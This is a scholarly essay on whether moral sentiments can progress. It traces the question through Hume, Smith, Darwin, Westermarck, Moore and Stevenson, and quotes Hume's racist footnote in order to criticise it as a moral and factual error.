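The rules of property are Hume's most detailed example of how moral feelings change. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he imagines people who do not yet have such rules and are not especially selfish. He thinks philosophers have exaggerated human selfishness, and that in most people the kind affections together outweigh the selfish ones. But people direct most of their kindness towards family and friends. A father may take his neighbour's grain out of love for his children, and the neighbour may take it back for the same reason. Because goods are scarce and easy to carry off, this narrow generosity can divide people almost as much as greed.

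At this stage, people blame anyone who puts a stranger before his own family, so their "natural uncultivated ideas of morality" reinforce their partiality instead of correcting it. Hume thus admits that the moral sentiments themselves need correcting, as well as selfish passions and mistaken beliefs.

The correction begins with self-interest. Each person sees that he would be better off if everyone left everyone else's possessions alone, and he is willing to do so as long as others do. Nobody has to make a promise, just as two men in a rowing boat pull together without promising to. People developed languages and money in much the same way. According to Hume, the rule takes hold gradually, as people learn again and again what happens when they break it. The love of gain is the only passion strong enough to control the love of gain, and it can do so because people acquire far more in a peaceful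 society than in a lawless one.

Moral approval of justice comes later. In a small group, everyone can see that theft threatens the peace, but in a nation the danger is more remote and people easily forget it when tempted. They still notice the harm when others behave unjustly. Even when an injustice is too distant to affect them, they sympathise with its victims and so disapprove of it. They extend this disapproval to their own unjust actions, partly because they sympathise with what other people think of them.

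Hume calls this development a "progress of the sentiments". Politicians speed it up by praising justice, parents teach it to their children, and everyone's concern for reputation strengthens it. The feelings of honour that children acquire this way can become almost as firm as those most essential to human nature. But he does not think politicians could have invented morality. If people had no natural feelings of approval and disapproval, they would not understand the words "honourable" and "dishonourable". Politicians can at most "extend the natural sentiments beyond their original bounds".

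The word "progress" does not establish that this change was an improvement. Reinel Sánchez (2012), in *David Hume, la imposibilidad de un progreso en los sentimientos morales*, points out that Hume also applies the word to the movement of thought, of the imagination and even of chyle, a digestive fluid. But the change was an improvement by Hume's standard of utility. In *Of Justice*, he holds that public utility is the sole origin of justice, and that reflection on its benefits is the sole foundation of its merit. People with stable property get more of what they wanted before they had any rules. Perpere Viñuales (2017), in *The idea of progress in the thought of David Hume*, similarly finds that Hume's belief in progress is based on utility, interest and the origin of society.

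The same standard can be used against particular rules of property. Hume says that all members of a society take part in the convention and that each gains from it. People whom the law treats as possessions do not gain from that law, so by Hume's standard they have a strong complaint. But his explanation of how the rules develop gives little reason to expect a remedy. Slaveholders can respect one another's property, prosper together and sincerely abhor theft without any of them having an interest in changing the law.

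Hume describes a further cause of change in his essay *Of Refinement in the Arts*. As industry and learning advance, people move to cities, form clubs and socialise, and their tempers and behaviour soften. Hume thinks they must feel "an encrease of humanity" just from the habit of conversing and giving each other pleasure. He concludes that industry, knowledge and humanity are linked by "an indissoluble chain". *Hume and the Customary Causes of Industry, Knowledge and Humanity* (2021) reads this passage as a claim about change over time, since Hume says the combination is found only in more polished ages.

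The claim goes further than anything in the *Dialogue*. An ancient who changed his mind about assassination would care about the public as much as before, whereas the people in these growing cities come to care more. The set of passions can still be fixed, because an old passion has only become stronger relative to the others. Hume did not think that a government could have the same effect by banning vices. In a passage quoted in AdamSmithWorks' *In Praise of Luxury*, he warns that banning harmful luxury, without curing sloth and indifference to others, would reduce industry and add nothing to people's charity or generosity.

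The essay is less convincing about how many people benefit from the new humanity. People who spend their evenings talking with and entertaining one another will most obviously become kinder to their companions. An eighteenth-century merchant in Bristol or Bordeaux could become a more considerate host while continuing to invest in slaving voyages.

### How much progress the texts allow

Hume never drew these passages together into a theory of moral progress, and his readers disagree about how to interpret them. Alix Cohen argued in 2000 that moral progress is a coherent idea in Hume if we distinguish the principles of human nature, which never change, from people's social nature, which does. She finds four ways people can change morally: they can revise their beliefs, they can try to change their own characters, governments can reward and punish them, and their civilisation can advance. She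 thinks that both their moral maxims and their behaviour can improve, though their behaviour can improve more.

Hume's remarks on assassination support the route through belief, and his account of refinement supports the route through civilisation. His account of magistrates supports the route through government, at least for conduct. Deliberate self-improvement is the most doubtful of the four, since he says that resolutions do little to cure our preference for what is near. In a passage on promises that Reinel Sánchez quotes, Hume also says that we can no more change our own sentiments than the motions of the heavens.

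There may be an indirect way round this. Grigoriev (2015), in *Hume and the Historicity of Human Nature*, quotes Hume's remark that custom first makes an action easier and then inclines us towards it. A stingy man cannot simply decide to enjoy giving, but he may come to enjoy it if he makes himself give regularly.

Cohen also thinks that, for Hume, moral improvement is a result of civilisation, not a cause. Reinel Sánchez argues the reverse, that civilisation was possible only because people had already learned to converse and to treat one another well. Hume's essay on refinement fits Cohen's view better, since he describes people becoming more humane by living in cities that are already flourishing. Still, his image of a chain linking industry, knowledge and humanity suggests that humanity may support the other two in turn.

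Michael Gill (2000) reads Hume as holding that human beings develop motives they did not have at first. His later chapter, *Hume's Progressive View of Human Nature* (2006), adds that Hume rejected the question of whether people are naturally good or bad. Hume's account of property supports Gill's reading. Suppose someone repays a loan that nobody else knows about, because she would otherwise think herself dishonest. Nobody could have had that motive before there was property to lend, yet Hume explains it entirely through interest, sympathy, habit and concern for reputation, which all existed before property did.

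This also suggests how to reconcile new motives with the claim that nothing material in our nature can change. The basic passions and the principles by which they combine might stay the same while people acquire new combinations. Hume doesn't say this explicitly, but it fits his remark that politicians can extend natural sentiments only because nature supplies the materials.

Annette Baier took the title of her 1991 book on the *Treatise*, *A Progress of Sentiments*, from a phrase of Hume's, and she treats the idea as central to the whole work. Hume's account of justice supports her reading, since in it people's wider sympathy corrects an earlier, more partial morality. But Hume uses the phrase only for the growth of a moral regard for justice, and he immediately adds that politicians encouraged this growth in order to govern more easily. Rulers can teach people to abhor dissent by the same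 methods they use to teach them to abhor theft. So some changes that follow the course Hume describes will be for the worse, and to tell which, we have to ask whom the new sentiment benefits and harms.

Reinel Sánchez denies that there is any progress in the sentiments. On his reading, Hume thinks that nature and habit determine what people feel, that people can act only on those feelings, and that they act only for economic advantage. At most, they can pretend to have moral feelings, which makes social life smoother but doesn't change the people themselves.

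He interprets Hume's account of cooperation as an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. In the iterated version they meet repeatedly, so each has to consider how the other will respond next time. Hume's example is two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Neither trusts the other to return a favour, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

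Repetition changes this. Suppose, for illustration, that a harvest is worth 10 to a farmer who has help and nothing to one who does not, and that helping costs 2. If both farmers help, each gains 10 − 2 = 8. If one accepts help but gives none, he gains 10 and the other loses 2. Over five years, two honest farmers gain 5 × 8 = 40 each. A farmer who cheats in the first year gains only 10 if nobody helps him afterwards. But one who waits until the fifth year to cheat gains (4 × 8) + 10 = 42. Reinel Sánchez concludes that a sufficiently cunning rogue will always be tempted to cheat.

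That temptation is real, but neither it nor the passages cited show that moral feeling is a pretence. When Hume writes that "we feign a new act of the mind", he is explaining what people imagine when they make a promise. They suppose that they perform a special act of willing an obligation, but Hume denies that any such act exists. He is not advising them to pretend to be virtuous. He also cannot have believed that people act only for economic advantage, since he observes that most heads of families spend the largest part of their fortunes on their wives and children. Determinism does not rule out change, because if custom and education shape people in regular ways, different customs and education will produce different people.

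Reinel Sánchez's point about the weakness of moral feeling is better supported. Hume concedes that sympathy with the public interest is "too weak to controul our passions". People may therefore learn to condemn an injustice long before they stop profiting from it. In the meantime they will often sound better than they are, though their disapproval may be sincere.

Grigoriev takes the more moderate view that Hume could accept changes in human nature, but not a break so complete that people on either side could not understand each other. He points out that Hume's examples of predictable behaviour often involve social roles, such as a jailer's refusal to let a prisoner escape. Since customs create these roles, the regularities may hold only in particular times and places. The passions Hume considers constant may also vary more than their names suggest. An ambition to restore the family name,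 for instance, is not much like an ambition to sell more goods online.

Grigoriev also stresses that Hume thought civilisation fragile. In Hume's view, we can change our situation but not our nature, so even the most cultivated people would behave much as their ancestors did if savage conditions returned. Any improvement that depends on laws, trade or education will last only as long as people maintain them.

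### The footnote in "Of National Characters"

Hume made a serious moral and factual error in his essay *Of National Characters* (1748), which asks why nations differ in character. Gill (2023) explains in *Of Racist Philosophers and Ravens* that most of the essay argues for "moral" causes such as government, poverty and plenty, and against physical causes such as air and climate. But Hume makes an exception for the peoples of the tropics and the polar regions, whom he calls inferior to the rest of the species.

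In the 1750s he added a footnote saying he suspected Black people of being naturally inferior to white people. He claimed they had produced no arts, no sciences and hardly any civilised nation, and that not one of the enslaved Black people across Europe had shown any sign of ingenuity. He had heard of a learned Black man in Jamaica, but assumed people admired him for slight accomplishments, as they might admire a parrot that speaks a few words plainly.

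Hume presented this as a conclusion from experience, so by the rule he gives in the *Dialogue*, "sounder reasoning and a larger experience" should have been able to correct it. He already had most of the reasoning he needed. In the same year he published the essay, he wrote that we suppose the faculties of the mind to be "naturally alike in every individual". He also explained how to investigate irregular effects, using the example of a stopped watch. A peasant can say only that it does not usually go right, but a watchmaker looks for a hidden cause, such as a grain of dust. Someone who reasoned like the watchmaker and found few famous scholars among enslaved people would ask what slavery had prevented them from learning.

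Hume also knew that limited experience can mislead. Grigoriev recalls Hume's example of an Indian prince who refused to believe reports of frost because he had never seen any. Hume knew little more about Africa than the prince knew about ice. His remark about the parrot is worse than ignorance, because he was dismissing a counterexample without examining it, and further experience can't correct people who treat every exception this way.

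The error could also distort moral feeling. In Hume's theory, we sympathise less with people whom we think unlike ourselves. A reader who accepted that nature had made "an original distinction between these breeds of men" would be likely to feel less for an enslaved person, and so have less reason to find out whether the claim was true. This could happen even though the footnote does not say that Black people suffer less than white people, and even though, in Hume's account of virtue, a person's happiness and misery matter whether or not they have any talent for science.

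Some of Hume's contemporaries opposed such views. According to Gill, Francis Hutcheson condemned anti-Black racism in the 1740s, and James Beattie of Aberdeen attacked the racism of Hume's essay in 1770. Since Hutcheson was also a sentimentalist, sentimentalism did not commit Hume to what he wrote. Gill adds that Hume elsewhere condemned trust in travellers' tales and simplistic explanations of complicated effects, both of which are faults of the footnote.

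The episode supports Hume's claim that people can correct moral errors by standards they already accept. It gives much less support to the hope that learning and polite company will lead them to do so. Hume had plenty of both, and he had several years to consider a published objection. For the 1777 edition, which appeared the year after his death, he reworded the first two sentences of the footnote but left its substance unchanged.

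## Custom, evolution and the widening of sympathy from Smith to Westermarck

Adam Smith was Hume's friend, came from the same society and held a similar theory of moral feeling. He had no more first-hand knowledge of Africa than Hume did, yet he reached the opposite view of its people. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he wrote that every captive from the African coast had a greatness of mind that his "sordid master" could often scarcely conceive, and he called the masters the refuse of Europe's jails. This praise is itself a stereotype, since Smith credits every people he calls savage with the same contempt for pain and death. His theory also explains, in more detail than Hume's, how a person can judge against the opinion of those around him.

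### The impartial spectator

In Hume's account, sympathy passes a feeling from one person to another. Smith treats it as an act of imagination, in which we put ourselves in someone's situation and feel what we would feel there. We approve of a man's anger or grief if ours would match it. When his conduct affects other people, we put ourselves in their place too. If we share their gratitude, we think he deserves a reward, and if we share their resentment, we think he deserves punishment. Because we only have to imagine the situation, we can resent an injury on behalf of someone who feels nothing, as Smith thinks we do for people who have been murdered.

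Smith held that someone who grew up entirely alone could no more judge his own character than see his own face. Other people act as a mirror. We notice what they praise and blame in us, and learn to look at ourselves as they do. But neighbours take sides and often misunderstand our motives, and we can't please all of them at once. So we begin to imagine what Smith calls the impartial spectator, an observer who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter, and ask whether he could sympathise with us.

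The spectator corrects partiality first. Smith imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man is sorry, reflects on how uncertain life is, and sleeps soundly. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake all night. Yet the thought of sacrificing a hundred million people to save the finger would horrify him. His sympathy with the Chinese is far too weak to explain his horror. Smith's explanation is that the man sees himself as the spectator would, as one person among many and no more important than any other, and dreads deserving the spectator's contempt.

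Smith's impartial spectator can also correct public opinion, because Smith distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. In the last edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, in 1790, he discussed Jean Calas, a merchant whom the authorities in Toulouse executed in 1762 for murdering his son. Calas was innocent, so a spectator who knew the facts would have acquitted him whatever the town believed. But Smith conceded that a person's confidence in this inner judge may falter when everyone around him condemns him. For Smith, his remaining comfort is then to appeal to an all-seeing God, which a naturalist cannot do.

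The people of Toulouse were wrong about what Calas had done. A whole society can also know what its members are doing and see nothing wrong with it.

### Infanticide and the power of custom

Part V of the book is about custom and fashion, which Smith thinks greatly influence our sense of beauty. Europeans were astonished that some North American peoples pressed their children's heads between boards into a nearly square shape. Yet for almost a century European ladies had been squeezing their own bodies into a similar shape, although people knew it caused deformities and disease.

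Smith thinks moral feelings are harder for custom to change, because they rest on stronger passions, and that no custom could reconcile us to a Nero. People who grow up amid violence and injustice still sense that such conduct is improper, but lose all sense of how terrible it is. Customs in different nations mostly affect how much of a quality people admire. The same degree of frugality would look miserly in a Polish nobleman and extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. Smith also thinks people become more humane as they become more secure, since those who are hungry and in danger can give little attention to anyone else. He doesn't treat this as simple progress, because he thinks civilised nations gain sensibility but may lose firmness, and that a nation's manners usually suit its circumstances.

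Smith thinks custom can distort moral judgment of particular practices, and his example is infanticide. Almost all the Greek states allowed parents to abandon newborn children to hunger or wild animals, and nobody blamed them for it. Smith suggests that the practice began in the earliest and poorest times, when parents often could not feed both themselves and a child. He finds it excusable then, as it would be for someone fleeing an enemy to drop an infant who was slowing him down, if otherwise both would die. The practice became familiar and continued after the necessity had passed. By the time of classical Athens, parents were doing it for convenience, and custom had kept them from noticing how dreadful it was. Even Aristotle recommended it in many cases, and Plato nowhere objected. Smith says they defended it with "far-fetched considerations of public utility".

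Hume had explained the same practice in his *Dialogue* by imagining what an Athenian father would say. The father kills his child because he loves it, and thinks the poverty it would inherit is worse than a death it cannot fear or feel. On this account, he has ordinary parental feelings but acts on them in a terrible way because of his beliefs about poverty and death, whereas on Smith's account his moral feeling has become dull. The two explanations call for different remedies. Hume's Athenian might change his mind if he learned that children born poor often live happily. Smith's Athenian might accept this and carry on, because he never thought the practice needed an excuse.

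Each explanation may be true of some parents. Hume's fits the desperately poor, while Smith's better explains why philosophers with no child to feed also approved. But Hume's is easier to reconcile with his claim that people's primary sentiments have not changed. If custom can stop people from feeling what they otherwise would about a dying infant, the sentiments are less constant than he supposed, at least in their effects.

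Smith sets a limit to this corruption. He says custom can authorise almost any single practice but can't pervert the general character of people's conduct, because a society whose members usually behaved that badly could not "subsist a moment". This is plausible, since people who routinely killed and robbed one another could not trade, raise families or defend themselves. But the limit protects only those whom a society needs to treat well in order to survive, which leaves room for cruelty to people without power. Athens, for example, survived for centuries while its citizens exposed infants and owned slaves.

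Smith's impartial spectator may be unable to criticise the society that formed it, because we build the spectator from the reactions of those around us. An Athenian could set aside his own interests, learn all the facts about exposing infants, and still imagine a spectator who shared Athens' indifference to the practice. He might reply to Smith that Smith's horror at infanticide was also a product of custom, since Smith wrote in a country whose religion and law condemned it.

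Smith's theory gives an Athenian critic of infanticide two arguments. Smith observes that even an enemy pities an infant, and that people regard killing one in war as the act of an enraged and cruel conqueror. If Athenians felt that way about a conqueror, the critic could ask them why a parent should feel less pity. He could also ask them to imagine themselves in the child's place and resent the injury on its behalf, as they would for a murdered adult. Both arguments start from feelings Athenians already had, and neither depends on the customs of eighteenth-century Scotland, so criticism from within Athenian society was possible. But by Smith's own account it did not occur to Plato or Aristotle, which suggests that such criticism is unreliable where custom has been at work longest.

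### Darwin's natural history of conscience

Hume and Smith took the capacity for sympathy as given, but Charles Darwin tried to explain where it came from. In *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised 1874), he argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. These instincts lead animals to enjoy the company of their group, feel some sympathy with its members and help them. Natural selection would strengthen these tendencies, because communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish and raise the most offspring.

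Darwin then turns to memory. Hunger and the desire for revenge are strong but brief, and they are hard to recall vividly once satisfied, whereas the social instincts are always present. Suppose, in invented numbers, that a hungry man's desire for a companion's food has a strength of 8 and his concern for the companion a strength of 5. He steals the food. The next day, his memory of hunger has a strength of only 2, while his concern is still 5. When he compares the two, he wishes he had acted differently and resolves to do so in future, which Darwin says is conscience. Darwin thinks a swallow that abandons her chicks to migrate would feel the same remorse if she could not stop picturing them dying of cold.

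Language then lets a community say how its members ought to behave, and people care about its opinion because they sympathise with those who praise and blame them. Finally, habit strengthens both sympathy and obedience. These last two steps also introduce error. Darwin notes that a man who refuses a duel may suffer agonies of shame, and that a Hindu who has eaten forbidden food may feel worse than if he had stolen. Public opinion only roughly reflects what is good for the community, and children who learn a belief early enough hold it almost as firmly as an instinct.

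At first, sympathy extends only to members of the group. No tribe could hold together if its members often murdered and robbed one another, so they condemn these acts among themselves, but they may honour a man for doing the same to outsiders. This adds a point missing from Smith's argument about survival, which is that a society must maintain certain conduct only towards its own members, and sometimes not even towards all of them. Darwin says that infanticide met with no reproach across much of the world because people thought it good for the tribe, or at least harmless to it. He drew on travellers' reports and ranked peoples in a way that few anthropologists would accept now, but the pattern of loyalty inside a group and indifference outside it does not depend on his ranking.

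Darwin writes that as tribes unite into nations, each person can see by the simplest reasoning that he ought to extend his sympathies to fellow citizens he has never met. After that, "only an artificial barrier" keeps him from extending them to all nations and races, although differences in appearance and habits can delay this for a long time. Kindness to animals is among the last forms of sympathy to develop. A few people practise it, the young learn it from their teaching and example, and it eventually becomes part of public opinion.

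The step from tribe to nation is easier to explain than the later ones, because fellow citizens depend on one another and share an interest in peace. A man can learn by reasoning that a foreigner suffers as he does, but on Darwin's theory his motive comes from social feeling, which evolved among groups that were often at war. Darwin says that kindness to animals seems to arise "incidentally" as sympathy becomes more tender and more widely spread. So natural selection explains why people can sympathise at all, but their sympathy widens mostly through teaching and example.

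Darwin concludes that man's standard of morality rises as he learns to trace remote consequences, gives up harmful customs, cares about other people's happiness and extends his sympathy. Some of this is better knowledge, which Hume could also count as improvement. The wider sympathy is harder to justify by Darwin's own standard. He proposes judging morality by the general good of the community, which he defines as raising the greatest number of individuals in full vigour and health. Kindness to animals, or to the disabled people he calls "useless members of society", need not increase that number. When he calls humanity to animals one of the noblest virtues, he seems to be judging by sympathies that had already widened.

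He also hoped that people might inherit virtuous habits, so that in the end virtue would be "triumphant". But he saw that people should then inherit senseless customs too, and he had found no evidence that they did. Biologists have since given up the idea that children inherit their parents' acquired habits, so a generation that learns to be kinder has to teach the next one.

### The conscience of a hive-bee

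Darwin thought that an intelligent social animal could have a morality different from ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. Such creatures would still have a conscience, and one who spared her brother might afterwards feel what a person feels after letting down a friend.

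The bee example strengthens the coherence objection because it undermines Hume's constant measure, a concern for human happiness that the whole species shares. Darwin accepts that the feeling is shared but makes it look like an accident of descent. A different history would have produced a different feeling, just as widely shared. A reformer who taught the bees to spare their brothers would be corrupting them by their own standard. Human nature also evolved, so its constancy over a few thousand years of recorded history does not make it permanent.

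Two critics attacked the example in 1872. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick said that a superior bee would surely hope for a milder solution to the problem of population. Darwin replied in his second edition that, judging by the habits of many peoples, humans had solved theirs partly by killing baby girls. His reply describes what people have done, but Sidgwick was asking what a more intelligent creature would come to want. Darwin's own theory gives Sidgwick some support. If intelligent bees had any sympathy with their brothers, reflection and habit might extend it, as Darwin thinks happened in humans. But intelligence would not produce sympathy in bees that had none.

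The writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that the example reversed the principles of social duty, and feared that accepting Darwin's theory would destroy human virtue. Darwin answered that she had overlooked the purpose of the bees' instincts, which evolved for the good of their community. His answer suggests a standard that bees and humans share. But if the good of the community determines what is right, killing infants is right whenever it helps the tribe, and Smith's complaint against Athens would depend only on whether the city was better off without the children.

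Whatever bees would approve of, a human being can condemn the killing by a rigid standard, one tied to the feelings people actually have now. But the bees and the Athenians could likewise judge us by their own feelings.

### Westermarck's theory of moral emotions

Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and sociologist, accepted much of this and drew the conclusion Cobbe feared. He set out his theory at length in *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906–08). According to *Westermarck's Ethical Relativism*, his 1932 book on ethics largely restated and explained the earlier one.

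In *Ethical Relativity*, Westermarck (1932) classes the moral emotions as retributive. Moral disapproval belongs to the same family as anger and revenge, which are hostile attitudes towards a living being that we regard as a cause of pain. Moral approval belongs with gratitude. His evidence is that we blame people in much the same circumstances as we get angry with them. If a man knocks against us, our anger and any thought of blaming him fade when we realise it was an accident. We also make allowances for compulsion and madness. Even a dog, he says, distinguishes between a person who kicks it and one who stumbles over it.

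Anger becomes moral disapproval when it is disinterested and at least appears to be impartial. Westermarck explains this change in two stages. First, people resent injuries to those they care about as well as to themselves. Then, in early societies, custom makes resentment public by setting rules for everyone, and the whole community disapproves of anyone who breaks them. Individuals can later disapprove of things that their society accepts. The theory explains well why blame so often comes with a wish to see the offender suffer. It does not by itself show that there are no moral facts, since a creature who could detect such facts might also get angry about them.

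Westermarck relies on moral disagreement for that conclusion, but he does not count every disagreement as evidence. Some arise from circumstances. Nomadic hunters who killed their aged parents often could not carry or feed them, and many of the old people wanted to be killed. Infanticide also arose from circumstances. It was most common among poor tribes and on islands with limited food, where parents might have to choose between killing a child and starving. Like Smith, Westermarck thinks such customs can outlast the hardship that produced them. Other disagreements arise from beliefs, especially religious ones, as with human sacrifice. He thinks neither kind refutes objective morality, because people who disagree about facts or face different conditions might still share the same principles.

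According to Westermarck, moral rules that once protected only members of a small group came to protect more and more people, and the immediate cause was that altruistic feeling widened. He accepts that religion and reasoning influenced this, but denies that impartiality by itself requires rules to cover everyone, or that reasoning alone could extend them so far. A tribe can apply its rules impartially among its own members while excluding all foreigners. Two societies might agree on every fact about how foreigners suffer, yet one might care more. The same is true of attitudes to animals.

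Westermarck concludes that moral change differs from scientific discovery because much of it does not come from better knowledge. Some moralists reply that everyone would agree on moral questions if they knew enough and had a sufficiently developed moral consciousness. He rejects this, and he has a point. Unless we can say what makes a moral consciousness developed without appealing to our own moral views, "sufficiently developed" seems to mean only that a person agrees with us.

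Westermarck also argues, less convincingly, that moral judgements can't have the universality of truth because goodness and badness come in degrees. Weight also comes in degrees, but it can still be true for everyone that one stone is heavier than another.

In the opening pages of the book, reprinted separately as *Ethics Are Relative*, Westermarck explains that objective moral values would have "a real existence apart from any reference to a human mind". He thinks there are none, and that people believe in them because education, custom and public opinion make their feelings look like perceptions. In his view, to call an act wrong is to express a tendency to feel moral disapproval of it. The judgement is true if the speaker has that tendency and false if he doesn't, as when a hypocrite condemns what he secretly approves of.

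Westermarck can still describe some changes as gains. He calls a moral judgement more enlightened the more knowledge and reflection influence it, and says that moral evolution largely consists in progress of this kind. People who stop punishing accidents as crimes have become more enlightened in this sense. But the widest change in his history, the growth of concern for strangers, need not involve any gain in knowledge. On his theory, he can report that this change happened and say that he approves of it, but nothing further would make it an improvement.

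### Moore's objection and Stevenson's reply

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that such a theory could not even explain how people disagree. In *The Nature of Moral Philosophy*, Moore (1922) took Westermarck's version as the most plausible of its type. Suppose I call an action wrong and you say it isn't. On Westermarck's view, I am saying that actions like this tend to make me indignant, and you are saying that they don't tend to make you indignant. Both statements may be true, so we no more contradict each other than if I said "I came from Cambridge today" and you said "I did not". Yet people do seem to disagree about moral questions, and Moore found it hard to believe that they could be so grossly mistaken in thinking that they do.

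The objection applies to different ages as well as to different people. A planter in 1750 says that slavery is not wrong, and his descendant today says that it is. If each is reporting his own tendency to feel, both may be accurate. The descendant has not contradicted the planter, so he can't have corrected him. This is step 5 of the coherence objection applied to the meaning of the words. Besides lacking a common standard, the two ages are talking about different things.

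Moore adds a second difficulty. Many people think that someone who believes in doing good to his enemies has a higher morality than someone who believes in doing good only to friends. Westermarck could mean by this only that he shares the first person's morality. But people who call a morality higher usually mean that the person who holds it has better moral taste, not just that they agree with him. Moore does not claim that his arguments are conclusive, and says that the matter is not one "to dogmatize upon".

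Westermarck replied that if one person calls a dish disagreeable and another denies it, we naturally say that they have different opinions, though each is only expressing a feeling. He thought that Moore's argument relied on an ambiguity in the word "opinion", which can mean either a judgement or a feeling. He admitted that most people mean more by "higher" than "mine", but said that they are under an illusion, because believing that a standard is objective does not make it so.

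The second answer is consistent, though it gives up the ordinary idea of moral progress. The first is less successful, because disputes about slavery tend to go differently from disputes about food. Two diners who realise they are only describing their tastes can drop the subject and each order what they like. An abolitionist who learns that a planter sincerely feels no indignation at slavery still has as much reason to argue with him as before.

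In a 1937 essay, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson separated disagreement in belief from what he later called disagreement in attitude. Suppose two friends are planning an evening together, and one wants to go to the cinema while the other wants to hear a symphony. Both may be right about all the facts, including what the other wants, and still disagree because they can't both have their way. Stevenson thought that moral disputes usually involve this sort of conflict, and that to call something wrong is chiefly to express an attitude and invite others to share it. In 1942 he used the distinction to answer Moore directly. He argued that Moore had shown, at most, that people who disagree about morals are not merely describing their own feelings, but not that one must be ascribing to an action a property that the other denies it has. In the same volume, Moore admitted that he felt inclined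 both to accept Stevenson's view and to reject it.

Stevenson's reply fits the abolitionist and the planter much better than Westermarck's does. They want incompatible things for the same human beings, so they cannot go their separate ways as two diners with different tastes can. Stevenson's reply also allows people in different ages to disagree. The planter's descendant disagrees with him because he opposes the slavery that the planter supported, even though the planter is dead and they have nothing to settle.

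This restores the conflict without deciding which of them is right. Stevenson thought that attitudes often depend on beliefs, so evidence may end a dispute. A planter who believed that enslaved people were content might change his attitude if he learned the truth. If he knew the truth and still approved of slavery, only persuasion would remain, and persuasion can spread contempt as well as sympathy. The disagreement between the planter and his descendant is also symmetrical. Later expressivists have therefore tried to explain how someone who expresses an attitude can also regard other attitudes, or even his own, as mistaken.

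## Whether "better" has a meaning if morality comes from attitudes

If some attitudes are mistaken, a sentimentalist has to say which ones to trust, and describing the attitudes people have does not settle that. Hume raised the general difficulty in the *Treatise*, where he complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be without explanation. In *Sentimentalism and the Is-Ought Problem*, Iwasa (2011) applies this complaint to Hume himself and to Adam Smith. Either they were only describing human nature and did not tell us how to live, or they were drawing guidance from a nature that includes vengefulness as well as sympathy.

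Iwasa's best example comes from Adam Smith, who thought that an impartial spectator can share a victim's resentment and wish to retaliate if the resentment is properly restrained. Smith also thought that pardoning an enemy often seems nobler than resenting him even in the most proper way. The spectator therefore approves of both retaliation and forgiveness, so the victim can't use the spectator's approval to choose between them. Iwasa objects that advising the victim to follow the nobler sentiment is circular if we can recognise noble sentiments only by consulting noble sentiments.

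Iwasa concludes that we need some standard other than the moral sentiments, but Iwasa's own case against resentment suggests a less drastic conclusion. Iwasa argues that retaliation can lead to endless conflict, and that we can restrain and reform offenders without it. This counts against retaliation because people want to live in peace, so Iwasa is using one human concern to criticise another. Many sentimentalists since the 1980s have tried to explain "better" in a similar way, and they disagree about how far such criticism can go.

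### Rigid and moving standards

David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first presented in 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as we can. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes does not value smoking. People can be wrong about values on this theory, because they may never have properly imagined what something is like. The most important questions for moral progress are who "we" are and what happens to values if we change. Lewis says the theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but adds that "it comes too close for comfort".

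Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, separates two ways of handling such changes. In a simplified version, let D(t, x) mean that the people of year t would disapprove of an act x if they considered it with the facts before them and their own interests set aside. A moving standard then has this form:

- An act x done in year t is wrong if and only if D(t, x).

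A rigid standard, as someone in 2026 would use it, has this form:

- An act x done in any year is wrong if and only if D(2026, x).

Suppose that in a slave-trading country in 1700, people accept slavery and killing animals for food but condemn leaving helpless old people to die. In 2026, people condemn slavery and leaving the old to die but accept killing animals for food. In an imagined 2300, they condemn slavery and killing animals for food but have come to accept leaving the old to die. The table shows on how many of the three practices the values of one age agree with the standard of another.

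| | Values of 1700 | Values of 2026 | Values of 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of 1700 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Standard of 2026 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Standard of 2300 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With a moving standard, we judge each age by its own row, so the scores are 3, 3 and 3. No age is wrong about anything, and nothing ever improves. With the rigid standard of 2026, the scores are 2, 3 and 1. Values improved between 1700 and 2026, but by 2300 they are worse than they were in 1700. A later age can get the maximum score of 3 only if its attitudes all match those of 2026. Even if the people of 2300 had changed their minds only about animals and still cared for the old, they would have lost a point, because any departure from present feelings is an error by definition.

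People in 2300 can make their own feelings the rigid standard. The scores are then 0, 1 and 3, and history looks like steady progress towards their own feelings.

A moving standard makes sense for some values. Klenk and van de Poel (2023), in *Not a Good Fix*, describe the Junkers G.38, an excellent civil aircraft in the 1930s that carried up to 34 passengers in comfort. It would be a poor one now because it is noisy and has too few seats, but today's experts don't think the experts of the 1930s were mistaken. Klenk and van de Poel conclude that the aircraft's value changed, not just people's convictions about it. But someone who condemns slavery today thinks its defenders in 1700 were mistaken, so a moving standard misdescribes the change in attitudes to slavery.

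A moving standard also faces Kauppinen's Missing Rigidity Problem, since slavery would become right if people came to approve of it. A rigid standard avoids this, but Vallentyne argues that adopting one makes someone a kind of objectivist. He compares moral terms with the word "water". We pick out water as the clear liquid we drink and find in rivers, but its chemical structure is what makes it water, so a different liquid in the rivers would not be water. Similarly, we might use our present disapproval to pick out a feature of actions, such as inflicting pain for fun. That feature would make an action wrong even if everybody later enjoyed watching it.

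This solves the problem but leaves open why our own disapproval should do the picking out. Michael Smith (1989) argues in *Dispositional Theories of Value* that someone who loves Leningrad has no grounds for disapproving of someone who loves Berlin, since neither has made a mistake. If caring about justice is like loving a city, I may still dislike people who don't care about it, and even the person I would be if I stopped caring. But that person would dislike me in return, and extending these dislikes to imaginary cases doesn't make either of them less arbitrary.

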